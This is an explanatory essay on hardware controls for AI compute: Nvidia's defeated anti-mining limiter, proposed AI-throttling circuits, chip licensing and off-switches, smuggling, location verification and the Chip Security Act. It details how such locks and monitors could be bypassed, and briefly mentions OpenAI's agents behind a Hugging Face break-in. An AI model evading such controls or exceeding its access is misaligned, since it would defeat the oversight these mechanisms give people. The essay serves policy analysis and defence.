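Nvidia had released a test driver, version 470.05, to developers and members of Microsoft's early-access programme for Windows. It admitted that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" that switched off the limiter in some configurations. According to Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, withdrawing the driver did not help because it carried Nvidia's genuine signature, which every card accepted, it had no expiry date, and too many people had copies for Nvidia to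 stop it spreading.

bit-tech's *GeForce RTX 3060 hash rate unleashed by development driver* reports a test in which a card's hash rate rose from 21.7 million hashes per second (MH/s) to more than 41 MH/s. The signature check had worked as designed, but it could verify only that Nvidia had made the driver, not whether Nvidia had meant to release it.

The driver's remaining checks still limited computers with several cards. It checked how wide a connection each card had to the rest of the computer and whether a display was attached, so only the main card ran at full speed. These features suggest that a computer is set up for gaming, but they don't show whether it is running a game. Tom's Hardware reported that miners soon found cheap ways to imitate them.

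Miners had good reason to try. Smith estimated that an RTX 3060 without the limiter made about $5 a day in profit, enough to recover its official price of $329 in 66 days. Halving the speed at least doubled that time, but a limited card could still pay for itself within several months.

### From partial workarounds to a full one

In May 2021, Wuebbling announced in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that Nvidia was extending the limiter to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, which would carry the label "Lite Hash Rate". Nvidia could not slow cards it had already sold without a limiter, because their owners could keep using the old drivers.

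The mining pool 2Miners tested successive versions of one mining program, NBMiner, on the RTX 3080 Ti, another card with the limiter:

| Version of NBMiner | Hash rate | Share of full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Limiter fully working | 64 MH/s | 55% |
| 15 August 2021 | 77–78 MH/s | 67% |
| 24 November 2021 | 83–85 MH/s | 72% |
| 8 May 2022 | 115–118 MH/s | 100% |

The first workaround seems to have exploited the limiter's imprecise detection of mining. Liu reports in *NBMiner Partially Cracks Nvidia Anti-Mining Limiter, Restores 70% Performance* that the developer advised miners to aim for 68% of full speed because that was the most stable setting. This suggests that the program stayed just below the level that triggered the limiter.

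In October 2021 a rival program, T-Rex, used the rest of the card by mining two currencies at once. According to Liu's *Cryptominers Bypass Nvidia LHR Limiters By Mining Two Coins at Once*, it gave up to 30% of the card's capacity to Ethereum and the remaining 70% to a currency such as Ravencoin, so only a small part of the work looked like Ethereum. This method needed more than 8 GB of memory, which ruled out some of the cheaper cards.

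The following February, a criminal group called Lapsus$ said it had stolen more than a terabyte of Nvidia's data, including source code for drivers and firmware. As ransom, it demanded that Nvidia remove the limiter, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Hackers who stole data from Nvidia demand the chipmaker remove cryptomining limitations* (2022). The group also claimed to be selling an unlocking tool. Tom's Hardware found that claim suspicious in *Nvidia Hackers Threaten to Release Mining-Limiter Killer*, since a group with such a tool would not need Nvidia's help.

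On 7 May 2022 the mining company NiceHash announced the first full unlock, and NBMiner followed a day later. NiceHash kept its method secret, and there is no public evidence that it used the stolen code. The weakness was probably in the software. Neowin's *NBMiner brings 100% Nvidia LHR unlock to Linux for the first time* says that NBMiner's version had been tested on one Windows driver and one Linux driver and might not work properly with others. A flaw in the chip would be unlikely to depend on the driver version. Miners had been able to study drivers on their own computers for more than a year. Nvidia's next drivers blocked NBMiner's method, so miners kept the old ones.

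The revised limiter on two newer cards lasted slightly longer, until NiceHash restored 90% of their mining speed (Tom's Hardware, *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*).

Ethereum abandoned mining on 15 September 2022, and Nvidia dropped the limiter about a month later. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) called it "practically pointless". That is a little harsh, since the limiter reduced mining on most of the cards for nearly a year and was fully unlocked only four months before Ethereum mining ended. Nvidia needed the limiter to work only until then, but a government trying to restrict AI would have no such end date.

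### Why AI is harder to recognise

AI has no equivalent of Ethash. Developers decide how large a model is, how it stores its numbers and in what order it processes them, and they can change any of this without asking anyone. Nearly all current models use matrix multiplication, which combines large tables of numbers, but so do games and many scientific simulations. Wuebbling's announcement of the extended limiter also advertised an "AI-powered" feature that raises a game's frame rate.

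A detector tuned to one AI model's pattern of computation would miss a rearranged version, while one that reacted to all heavy matrix multiplication would slow chips used by physicists and gamers. Mixing AI with other work might also hide it, as mining two currencies at once hid mining from Nvidia's limiter.

A chip could measure its work in more general terms. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists energy, clock cycles, multiplications and data moved to and from memory among the quantities that might distinguish one kind of work from another. Modern GPUs already track many of these, but *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) notes that anyone with full control of the host computer, including its owner, can reset, forge or suppress the counters on chips such as Nvidia's H100.

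Another approach is to limit how chips connect, which doesn't require detecting what kind of work they are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a "Fixed Set" proposal, under which a chip could exchange data quickly only with a small group of approved chips. This would hinder the largest training runs, which need thousands of chips working together. But no chip has such a limit yet, and it would do little to stop people from running models that are already trained, since one such model, Kimi K3, runs on eight chips.

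### Slowing the memory instead of the calculation

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, July 2026) proposes circuits that would let a chip run AI at full speed until ordered to slow it down. The Princeton design restricts parts of the chip's memory system that language models depend on more than most other programs do, without recognising whether a program is AI.

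A GPU's processing cores get their data through several layers of memory. Each core has a small, fast "shared memory" for its own calculations. All the cores use a larger store, the L2 cache, and beyond that is the main memory, which is bigger and slower. A language model uses these layers differently when reading a prompt (prefill) and writing the answer (decode). During prefill, it processes many tokens together and reuses the same data repeatedly, so it needs plenty of cache. During decode, it produces one token at a time and spends much of its time waiting for data.

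Ma and Forzani chose four throttles and measured how much speed each phase lost at the strongest setting, which left an eighth of the resource or multiplied the delay by eight:

| Throttle | How it works | Loss in prefill | Loss in decode |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 size | Puts no new data in most of the cache | 80% | 3% |
| L2 delay | Holds each request for extra clock cycles | 3% | 80% |
| L2 bandwidth | Spaces out the cache's replies | 66% | 19% |
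| Shared-memory access | Lets a core reach fewer sections at once | 63% | 17% |

A loss of 80% means the work takes five times as long. Slowing a whole conversation that much would require at least two throttles, because no single throttle strongly affects both prefill and decode. When the chip handles a large enough batch of requests together, decode behaves like prefill, so an operator could avoid the delay throttle by answering many users at once, unless another throttle was also active.

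Ma and Forzani also tried the throttles on six programs other than language models, taken from Nvidia's collection of samples and covering science, graphics and format conversion. These generally slowed far less, except for FDTD3d, a grid-based calculation that also relies on shared memory. Switching off processing cores instead slowed nearly everything. Lowering clock speeds, the method Peddie said Nvidia's limiter used, could cut prefill by as much as 87%, but they set it aside because it was less selective.

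Six sample programs are weak evidence that other users would hardly notice the slowdown. A scientific program that spends most of its time multiplying large matrices would probably slow about as much as prefill, because the circuits respond to how a program uses memory, whatever its purpose.

Nobody has built the circuits. Ma and Forzani tested them in a program that simulates a GPU cycle by cycle, set up to resemble Nvidia's A100, released in 2020. They estimated the slowdown for three complete language models by adding up simulated times for the main operations. They expect similar results on newer chips, which have the same basic layers of memory, but the exact slowdown could differ.

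The throttles would at least add little hardware. Each needs no more than about 10,700 extra one-bit storage cells, on a chip with tens of billions of transistors. Each switches in one clock cycle, and the slowest of the three that act on prefill takes full effect after about 80,000 cycles, or 57 microseconds at the A100's clock speed. The paper's figure of about 50 milliseconds is a slip.

### Who would tell the chip to slow down

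Ma and Forzani place the throttles inside the chip, where no software could turn them off, not even a driver or an AI model with full control of the computer. The kind of attack that probably defeated Nvidia's limiter in 2022 would therefore fail. They also assume that a person with physical access to the chip cannot alter its circuits. They argue that rewriting the AI program would gain little because the versions they tested already adapt well to scarce memory.

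The design does not specify how to detect that a model is misbehaving. A detector on the chip might do this, but building one would require a much better understanding of what happens inside models. Alternatively, a trusted authority could send the chip a signed order to slow down. An owner could block that order just as they could block a stop command, unless the chip slowed down whenever its permission to run at full speed expired.

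Requiring signed orders would not rule out another mistake like driver 470.05. If the authority mistakenly signed an order to lift the throttle, and the order worked on every chip and never expired, anyone could copy it and use it indefinitely. Naming one chip and an end date in each order would limit the damage. Ma and Forzani require cryptographic checks on the order but don't specify its contents.

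Slowing a model is also much weaker than stopping it. Five throttled chips can do as much work as one at full speed, although each answer still takes longer. Ma and Forzani argue that a slowdown gives people time to investigate, which is true if somebody has noticed a problem. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents only after it had ended, so nobody would have ordered a slowdown while it was happening.

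The throttles would exist only on new chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a warning that hardware "typically takes years to design and manufacture", and that new accelerators take even longer to displace old ones. Nvidia's limiter also applied only to new cards, so miners who wanted full speed in 2021 could buy an older one.

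## Licences and off-switches built into AI chips

An AI accelerator could require a licence to do any work and stop when the licence expired. Unlike a chip designed to slow down AI, it would not have to detect what kind of work it was doing, and whoever controlled the licence would not need to know which model was running or who had copied it. A private copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot cannot recall, would stop along with everything else on the machine.

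Blocking messages to the chip would not keep it running, because its licence would still expire. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, because the owner can carry each renewal to the machine on a memory stick. Engineers therefore call this offline licensing.

### How a chip renews its permission

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes the exchange between a chip and the authority that licenses it. Petrie is also the first author of the flexHEG proposal. The steps are:

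1. When the owner switches on the chip, its usage allowance, $u$, is zero, and it can't do any useful work. It generates a fresh random number, $n$.
2. The owner sends $n$ to the authority.
3. If the authority approves, it signs the number with its private key, $s$, and returns the result, $\mathrm{Sign}_s(n)$. This is the licence.
4. The chip checks the signature with the matching public key, which the manufacturer has wired permanently into the circuit. If the licence is valid for $n$, the chip adds a fixed amount, $A$, to its allowance.
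5. Every operation reduces $u$ by one. When $u$ reaches zero, the chip halts until it receives another licence.

The random number prevents the owner from saving one licence and using it again. Petrie's chips would use 128-bit numbers, and after 36 trillion licences the chance that a new number matched an old one would be about $10^{-25}$. The random number also limits the damage if the authority signs a licence by mistake, because that licence would give only one chip one extra allowance. Nvidia could not contain its leaked driver because every RTX 3060 accepted the same signature.

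Because the chip counts operations, it doesn't need a protected clock. If a circuit on the chip can perform a billion operations per second, the authority could grant 86.4 trillion operations, enough for a day of continuous work. A chip that was busy only a tenth of the time would take ten days to use them up. The authority would know how much computation a chip could still do after a decision to stop, but not when it would finish. That is acceptable for limiting a large training run, which keeps its chips busy, but less useful against an AI agent that does a little work each hour.

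Restarts are inconvenient for honest owners because the allowance returns to zero when the power goes off. Nobody can prepare the next licence in advance, since the chip has not yet generated its random number. After a power cut, every accelerator in a data centre would need a new licence before it could resume. Petrie suggests making licences last for days and keeping a satellite link or a courier in reserve in case the network fails, although longer licences would not help with a power cut.

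The chip in this design also holds no secret, so it cannot prove its identity. A company with 1,000 registered chips could leave some of them idle and request licences for smuggled ones instead. The authority could limit how many licences the company received, and so how much computing it did, but it would need a device key or an inspection to find out which chips the company was using.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

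If an accelerator checked its licence in only one place, an attacker could target that circuit by cutting a wire, or by using a laser or a jolt of voltage to disrupt the check at the right moment. Petrie instead proposes spreading thousands of "security blocks" across the chip. Each goes through the five steps independently and controls a small but essential function, such as adding numbers or sending data left or right depending on the first bit of its address. When a block's allowance runs out, its function stops and the chip produces faulty results.

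The blocks would take up little space. The circuit that checks a signature needs about 9,000 logic gates, and the whole block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use fewer than 400 million transistors, or less than 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100.

Defenders usually have to succeed every time, while an attacker has to succeed only once. With many blocks, the attacker is the one who has to keep succeeding, without damaging the function that each block controls. If an attempt on one block works with probability $q$, and the attempts are independent, the chance of opening all $N$ blocks is

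$$q^N.$$

An attacker who succeeds 99% of the time on each block has about a one in 23,000 chance of succeeding on all 1,000 blocks of a chip. The real odds would be somewhat better for the attacker, who might manage without a few blocks. Chip makers already sell accelerators with some faulty cores switched off.

Attackers edit finished chips with a focused ion beam, a machine that can cut and rejoin microscopic wires. Most of these machines cannot resolve features as small as those on current AI accelerators. Petrie would also place each block's security transistors right beside the ones that do its essential work, so a slightly misplaced cut would ruin both.

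The calculation fails if the attempts are not independent. A mistake in the shared circuit design, or a trick that makes the random numbers predictable, might open every block at once. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several types of block on each chip:

- A block without a random number generator would combine its own identity number with a counter made of tiny fuses, and blow one fuse for each licence. Daily licences for five years would need about 2,000 fuses.
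- A block without public-key cryptography would share a secret key with the authority. This protects against quantum computers, which may one day forge the signatures that the main design relies on.
- A block with no cryptography at all would store a long string of secret bits and ask the authority to repeat some of them.

The last type uses a simple circuit to protect against forgery. Each block stores 10,000 secret bits, and its random number selects 50 that the licence must contain. Petrie assumes about 100 licences over five years, so an eavesdropper would learn at most 5,000 bits, or half the secret. To forge the next licence, they would have to guess about 25 of the 50 bits, which could take $2^{25}$ (about 34 million) attempts, or roughly a year with a one-second delay after each attempt.

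This is too optimistic if the block issues a new request after every wrong guess. Some requests will by chance contain few unknown bits, so the average chance of success per attempt is $(3/4)^{50}$, about one in 1.8 million. The forger would need a few weeks, and the forged licence would last a month. The block could prevent this by keeping the same request until it received a correct answer.

Renewing a licence requires little data. For each block, the 128-bit random number takes 16 bytes and a typical signature takes 64, so a chip with 1,000 blocks would exchange about 80 kilobytes per renewal. A data centre with 100,000 such chips would exchange about 8 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

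Engineers have built the main components, including compact signature circuits and random number generators with fewer than 100 gates, but the complete security block is a design for a future generation of accelerators. Petrie earlier proposed checking licences in firmware, using security hardware that chips already contain. This would be quicker to introduce, but it would again give an attacker a single target.

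The main purpose is to stop anyone from secretly unlocking 10,000 or more chips, for example in a project with a billion-dollar budget. Petrie treats a government as a harder opponent because it might plant a flaw during manufacturing. To find such a flaw, inspectors would have to take apart a sample of finished chips and compare them with the approved design.

An attacker who breaks the lock on one chip can use only that chip, while decrypted weights can be copied and shared with everyone. A single successful attack therefore undermines an off-switch in the chip less than it undermines encryption of the weights, as long as unlocking each chip stays expensive and the authority's signing key stays secret.

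### The flexHEG guarantee processor

A licence for the whole chip cannot allow a hospital's language model while blocking an enormous training run. Petrie and colleagues want to make such distinctions with flexHEG's guarantee processor, a second processor that can read all the data and instructions passing between the AI chip and the outside world. The AI chip and its memory are sealed in the same tamper-detecting enclosure, so the chip's owner cannot use an interposer to read the data passing between them, as attackers did with server processors.

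The guarantee processor could count the computation in a training run and sign the total. Processors in different machines could combine their counts, so a developer could prove that it had trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computation, without revealing how. A government could give its rivals the same assurance about its own laboratories.

Besides limiting the size of training runs, the firmware could stop a chip from working far from an approved location or require a licence only for very large jobs. The chip's owner might set these rules, or a group of governments might have to agree on every change. The required interval between firmware updates could be shorter in a crisis and longer in quiet times.

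Petrie and colleagues separate the guarantee processor from the enclosure's tamper response, which can destroy the chip, so that nobody can trigger that response with a remote message. A chip that stopped because it lacked an update or a licence would start again once its owner got one.

FlexHEG is more adaptable than the security blocks, but its protection depends on one processor, one enclosure and one set of secrets. A future chip could use both. The guarantee processor would apply detailed rules, and the blocks would still enforce a simple licence if somebody defeated the processor. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of flexHEG is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules can be. They also say it could govern only the most advanced AI systems, since less powerful ones can run on ordinary hardware.

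### Old, foreign and smuggled chips

Neither design can lock a chip that is already in use. As the world's computing power grows, however, existing chips make up a shrinking share of it. If the total doubles every $d$ months, every new chip has the lock, and nobody scraps an old one, then after $t$ months the unlocked share is

$$2^{-t/d}.$$

With a doubling time of nine months, three years contain four doublings, and the unlocked share is $1/16$, or about 6%. The nine months are an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

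| Assumed doubling time | Unlocked share after 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| 9 months | 6% | 1% |
| 12 months | 13% | 3% |
| 18 months | 25% | 10% |

Old chips wear out, which would make these shares smaller. Counting the three years from the date a government decides to require the lock would cause a much larger error, because they begin only when makers stop selling chips without it. If designing and manufacturing the new chips took another three years, the unlocked share would not fall to 6% until six years after the decision. The stock of unlocked chips would have grown 16-fold before makers stopped selling them.

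Some new chips will also lack the lock, because they come from a country outside the scheme. If they supply a fraction $f$ of the new computing power, the unlocked share becomes

$$2^{-t/d}+f\left(1-2^{-t/d}\right).$$

With $f$ at 20% and a doubling time of nine months, 25% of the world's AI computing power would be unlocked after three years, and the share would never fall below 20%. Huawei already makes accelerators that can run Kimi K3, and an American licence requirement would not apply to them. The requirement might even increase $f$, since some buyers would choose a Chinese chip to avoid depending on an American licence.

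Chips smuggled before the scheme started would also keep working. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with the researcher Jacob Feldgoise about a CSET report, quotes an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Together, those chips have about as much computing power as one or two of the leading AI supercomputers had in early 2026.

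The estimate is very uncertain because researchers have to guess how much smuggling remains hidden. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes. The true total is twice the known amount if half the smuggling is hidden, and ten times the known amount if 90% is hidden.

How much these chips matter depends on what a government wants to prevent. Someone training the largest models competes with everyone else's computing power, so having only a small share of the total is a serious handicap, but running a finished model takes only a fixed number of chips. Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 on 32 H100s. At that rate, 450,000 chips of that class could run about 14,000 copies, even as the world's total computing power grows.

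A chip with the lock is much less attractive to smuggle, because it would stop working when its first licence ran out, unless the smuggler could divert licences from registered chips. Deterring smuggling is probably the most practical reason for governments to want licences, and it does not depend on anyone detecting a dangerous model. The proposed laws closest to passing in late 2026 also target smuggling, but with a weaker tool.

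### What the Chip Security Act asks for

Reuters reported in 2025 that Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who has designed computer chips, originally wanted a law requiring regulators to write rules for tracking exported chips and for preventing unlicensed ones from starting up. TrendForce, a market research firm, noted that blocking chips would be technically harder than locating them.

That May, Foster and seven other lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, which kept only the tracking as a firm requirement. According to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), makers would have to build location verification into their chips before exporting them. A summary on Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* says the bill also left open the possibility of further security measures, including remote kill switches.

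A House committee approved a revised text of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes its main provision. Within a year of the law taking effect, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require exported chips to have a security mechanism that "enables reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted". The definition of a security mechanism covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, and includes periodic audits at the buyer's site. The quoted wording does not require a chip to stop working if it has been diverted.

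The provision also applies only to chips that leave the United States or change hands abroad. Even if Congress later added a duty to disable chips, that duty would not apply to chips in American data centres unless Congress also widened the law's scope.

Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal experience, objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, so an owner could prepare for them. The objection seems right, because an owner with missing chips could borrow replacements for the day of the audit. A strict Commerce Department could prevent this by making its visits unannounced or by choosing a different method.

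In December 2026 the bill came close to becoming law as part of the annual defence bill. The leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December, and a senior House Republican released it in the House the same day. The text contains the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). In *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report that the tracking measure sets new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and that the House could vote that week.

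The bill still needed approval from both chambers and the president's signature, but its chances were good. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*), and the last committee chairman whose consent was needed for the chip measures had agreed on 3 December.

In the other measures, a "licence" is instead a legal permission that a company has to obtain. A former White House official told Shepardson and Freifeld that the bill would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and make the Commerce Department require a licence for remote access to AI chips. A company that ignored the licence requirement could face prosecution, but its chips would keep running.

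### How to find a chip abroad

CSET compared five ways to verify a chip's location: physical inspections, sending chips in for inspection, video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation. It asked whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and one kind of geolocation currently meet all four criteria.

The geolocation method that passed measures how long a signal takes to travel from a trusted server to the chip and back. No signal can travel faster than light, and in the glass fibres of the internet it covers about 200,000 kilometres per second. If the reply arrives after $t$ seconds over a fibre connection, the chip's distance from the server is at most

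$$\frac{200{,}000\,t}{2}\ \text{kilometres}.$$

A reply within one thousandth of a second means the chip is no more than 100 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen cannot pass as one in Singapore, about 2,600 kilometres away, because its reply would take at least 26 thousandths of a second. The owner can delay a reply but not speed it up. A busy network can also delay replies from a chip that hasn't been moved, so a slow reply is a reason to investigate but does not prove smuggling. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites CSET's figure of about 20 miles for the best accuracy.

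The chip has to sign its reply with a device key, since otherwise any computer near the server could reply in its place. The TEE.fail attack showed that people with physical access to a machine can extract such keys from server processors. A smuggler who did the same to an accelerator could leave the key on a cheap computer in Singapore and move the accelerator to Shenzhen. This would take money and skill for every chip, and CSET expects such expense and difficulty to deter some smugglers, though it cannot say how many.

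CSET compared costs in more than ten million simulated scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals. CSET still recommends inspections as a follow-up, because somebody has to visit the site when a chip doesn't respond. Timed signals also don't work for machines that are kept offline for good reasons. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, says the option of on-site audits protects such installations.

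In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives had told him otherwise. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) cites an MIT Technology Review interview in which he remembered their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation.

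Foster sponsored the bill and has an interest in this version of events. But the Center for AI Safety Action Fund also quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop", and says working prototypes exist on the H100. It accuses the trade associations of creating a catch-22 by wanting proof from worldwide use before the law could require anyone to use the checks.

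Nvidia's later actions make "infeasible" hard to defend. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips. The tool uses server data and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that the Commerce Department uses its records in audits.

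The owners of those chips agreed to install the software. The estimated number of smuggled chips is more than four times as large, and smugglers will not install it voluntarily. Nvidia can refuse to sell more chips to a cloud company that doesn't comply, but someone who bought chips from a reseller may never have dealt with Nvidia.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips. But on 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Caro, 2026, *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*).

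Foster told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a stricter bill than the defence bill in 2027. It would require licences to operate advanced GPUs and verification of the licence before a chip could connect. This would revive the half of his original plan that the Chip Security Act left out. Nvidia has strongly opposed the idea.

### Nvidia's case against kill switches

In an August 2025 post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., set out the company's opposition to controls that could disable its chips remotely without the user's knowledge or consent. He listed systems that depend on the chips, including hospital scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars.

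Its main argument is that a built-in way to disable a chip also gives criminals a way to attack it. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) quotes the post as saying "there is no such thing as a ‘good’ secret backdoor".

Neither of Petrie's proposals is secret. The owner would know about the licence and take part in every renewal. The main type of security block contains no password for a hacker to find. Someone who stole the authority's signing key could run chips without permission but could not use it to halt other people's chips. Petrie also proposes separate keys for different batches of chips, so that one stolen key would not unlock them all.

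Chips could also be shut down by accident or malice, though. A hacker who cut off a data centre's licence renewals could halt it within days. Destroying every copy of the signing key would permanently disable all the chips that relied on it, because the manufacturer has wired the matching public key into them. Petrie suggests keeping encrypted backups of the signing key in several countries or regions, but each backup is another copy that could be stolen.

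A licence law could exempt hospital scanners, cars and gaming cards, and apply only to the accelerators in large data centres. This would address much of Reber's list, but it would not protect a hospital that had moved its computing work to a data centre.

Reber compares kill switches to the Clipper chip, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. The US government promoted this encryption chip in the 1990s and planned to hold copies of its keys so that investigators could listen to calls. A researcher found a serious flaw in it, and the public did not want it. The comparison is a fair warning about keys that the whole system depends on. But a licence can only allow or prevent a chip's work and reveals nothing about it, whereas Clipper gave the keyholder access to private conversations.

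Nvidia prefers to offer software features that users control, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs*. These features can help an owner find a stolen machine or monitor its temperature, but they cannot restrain an owner who wants to misuse the chips, because that owner can switch them off.

### Who would hold the keys

Chinese officials suspected Nvidia of having already built a kill switch. In 2025, after the United States allowed sales of the H20, an accelerator designed for the Chinese market, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether the chip had a backdoor (PC Gamer, *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor, says Nvidia*). Nvidia denied that it did. A year later Beijing denounced the plan to add the three chip measures to the defence bill, calling the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat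 to global supply chains*).

If the US government alone issued the licences, Chinese buyers' chips would contain the kill switch they had complained about. Petrie and colleagues want every part of flexHEG to be open to inspection so that foreign engineers could confirm it had no hidden functions. That would address the fear of a secret backdoor, but it would not reassure anyone worried about a known one controlled by another government.

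People inside the United States also have reason to worry. In June the Commerce Department needed Anthropic's cooperation to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company could in principle have gone to court first. An authority that licensed the chips would only have to stop signing licences. It could pressure a newspaper, a university or a political opponent's company in the same way, without issuing an order that a judge could review.

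Both proposals would divide the power among several keyholders. Suppose there are $m$ of them and a chip accepts a licence only if at least $k$ have signed it. A thief would need $k$ keys to forge a licence. But any

$$m-k+1$$

keyholders could shut the chip down by refusing to sign. With five governments and $k=4$, two of them could stop every chip in the scheme. With $k=2$, four would have to refuse, but two could keep the chips running against the wishes of the other three. Raising $k$ makes licences harder to forge and chips easier to stop, so governments would have to decide which mistake they feared more. Petrie leaves that decision outside his paper.

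Petrie and colleagues also discuss limiting what the keyholders can forbid. Some types of work could be permanently allowed. Chips for small users might be restricted only in how many could work together. These protections would keep a hospital's computers out of a political dispute, but they would also let anyone with a small group of chips continue running a model that the keyholders wanted to stop.
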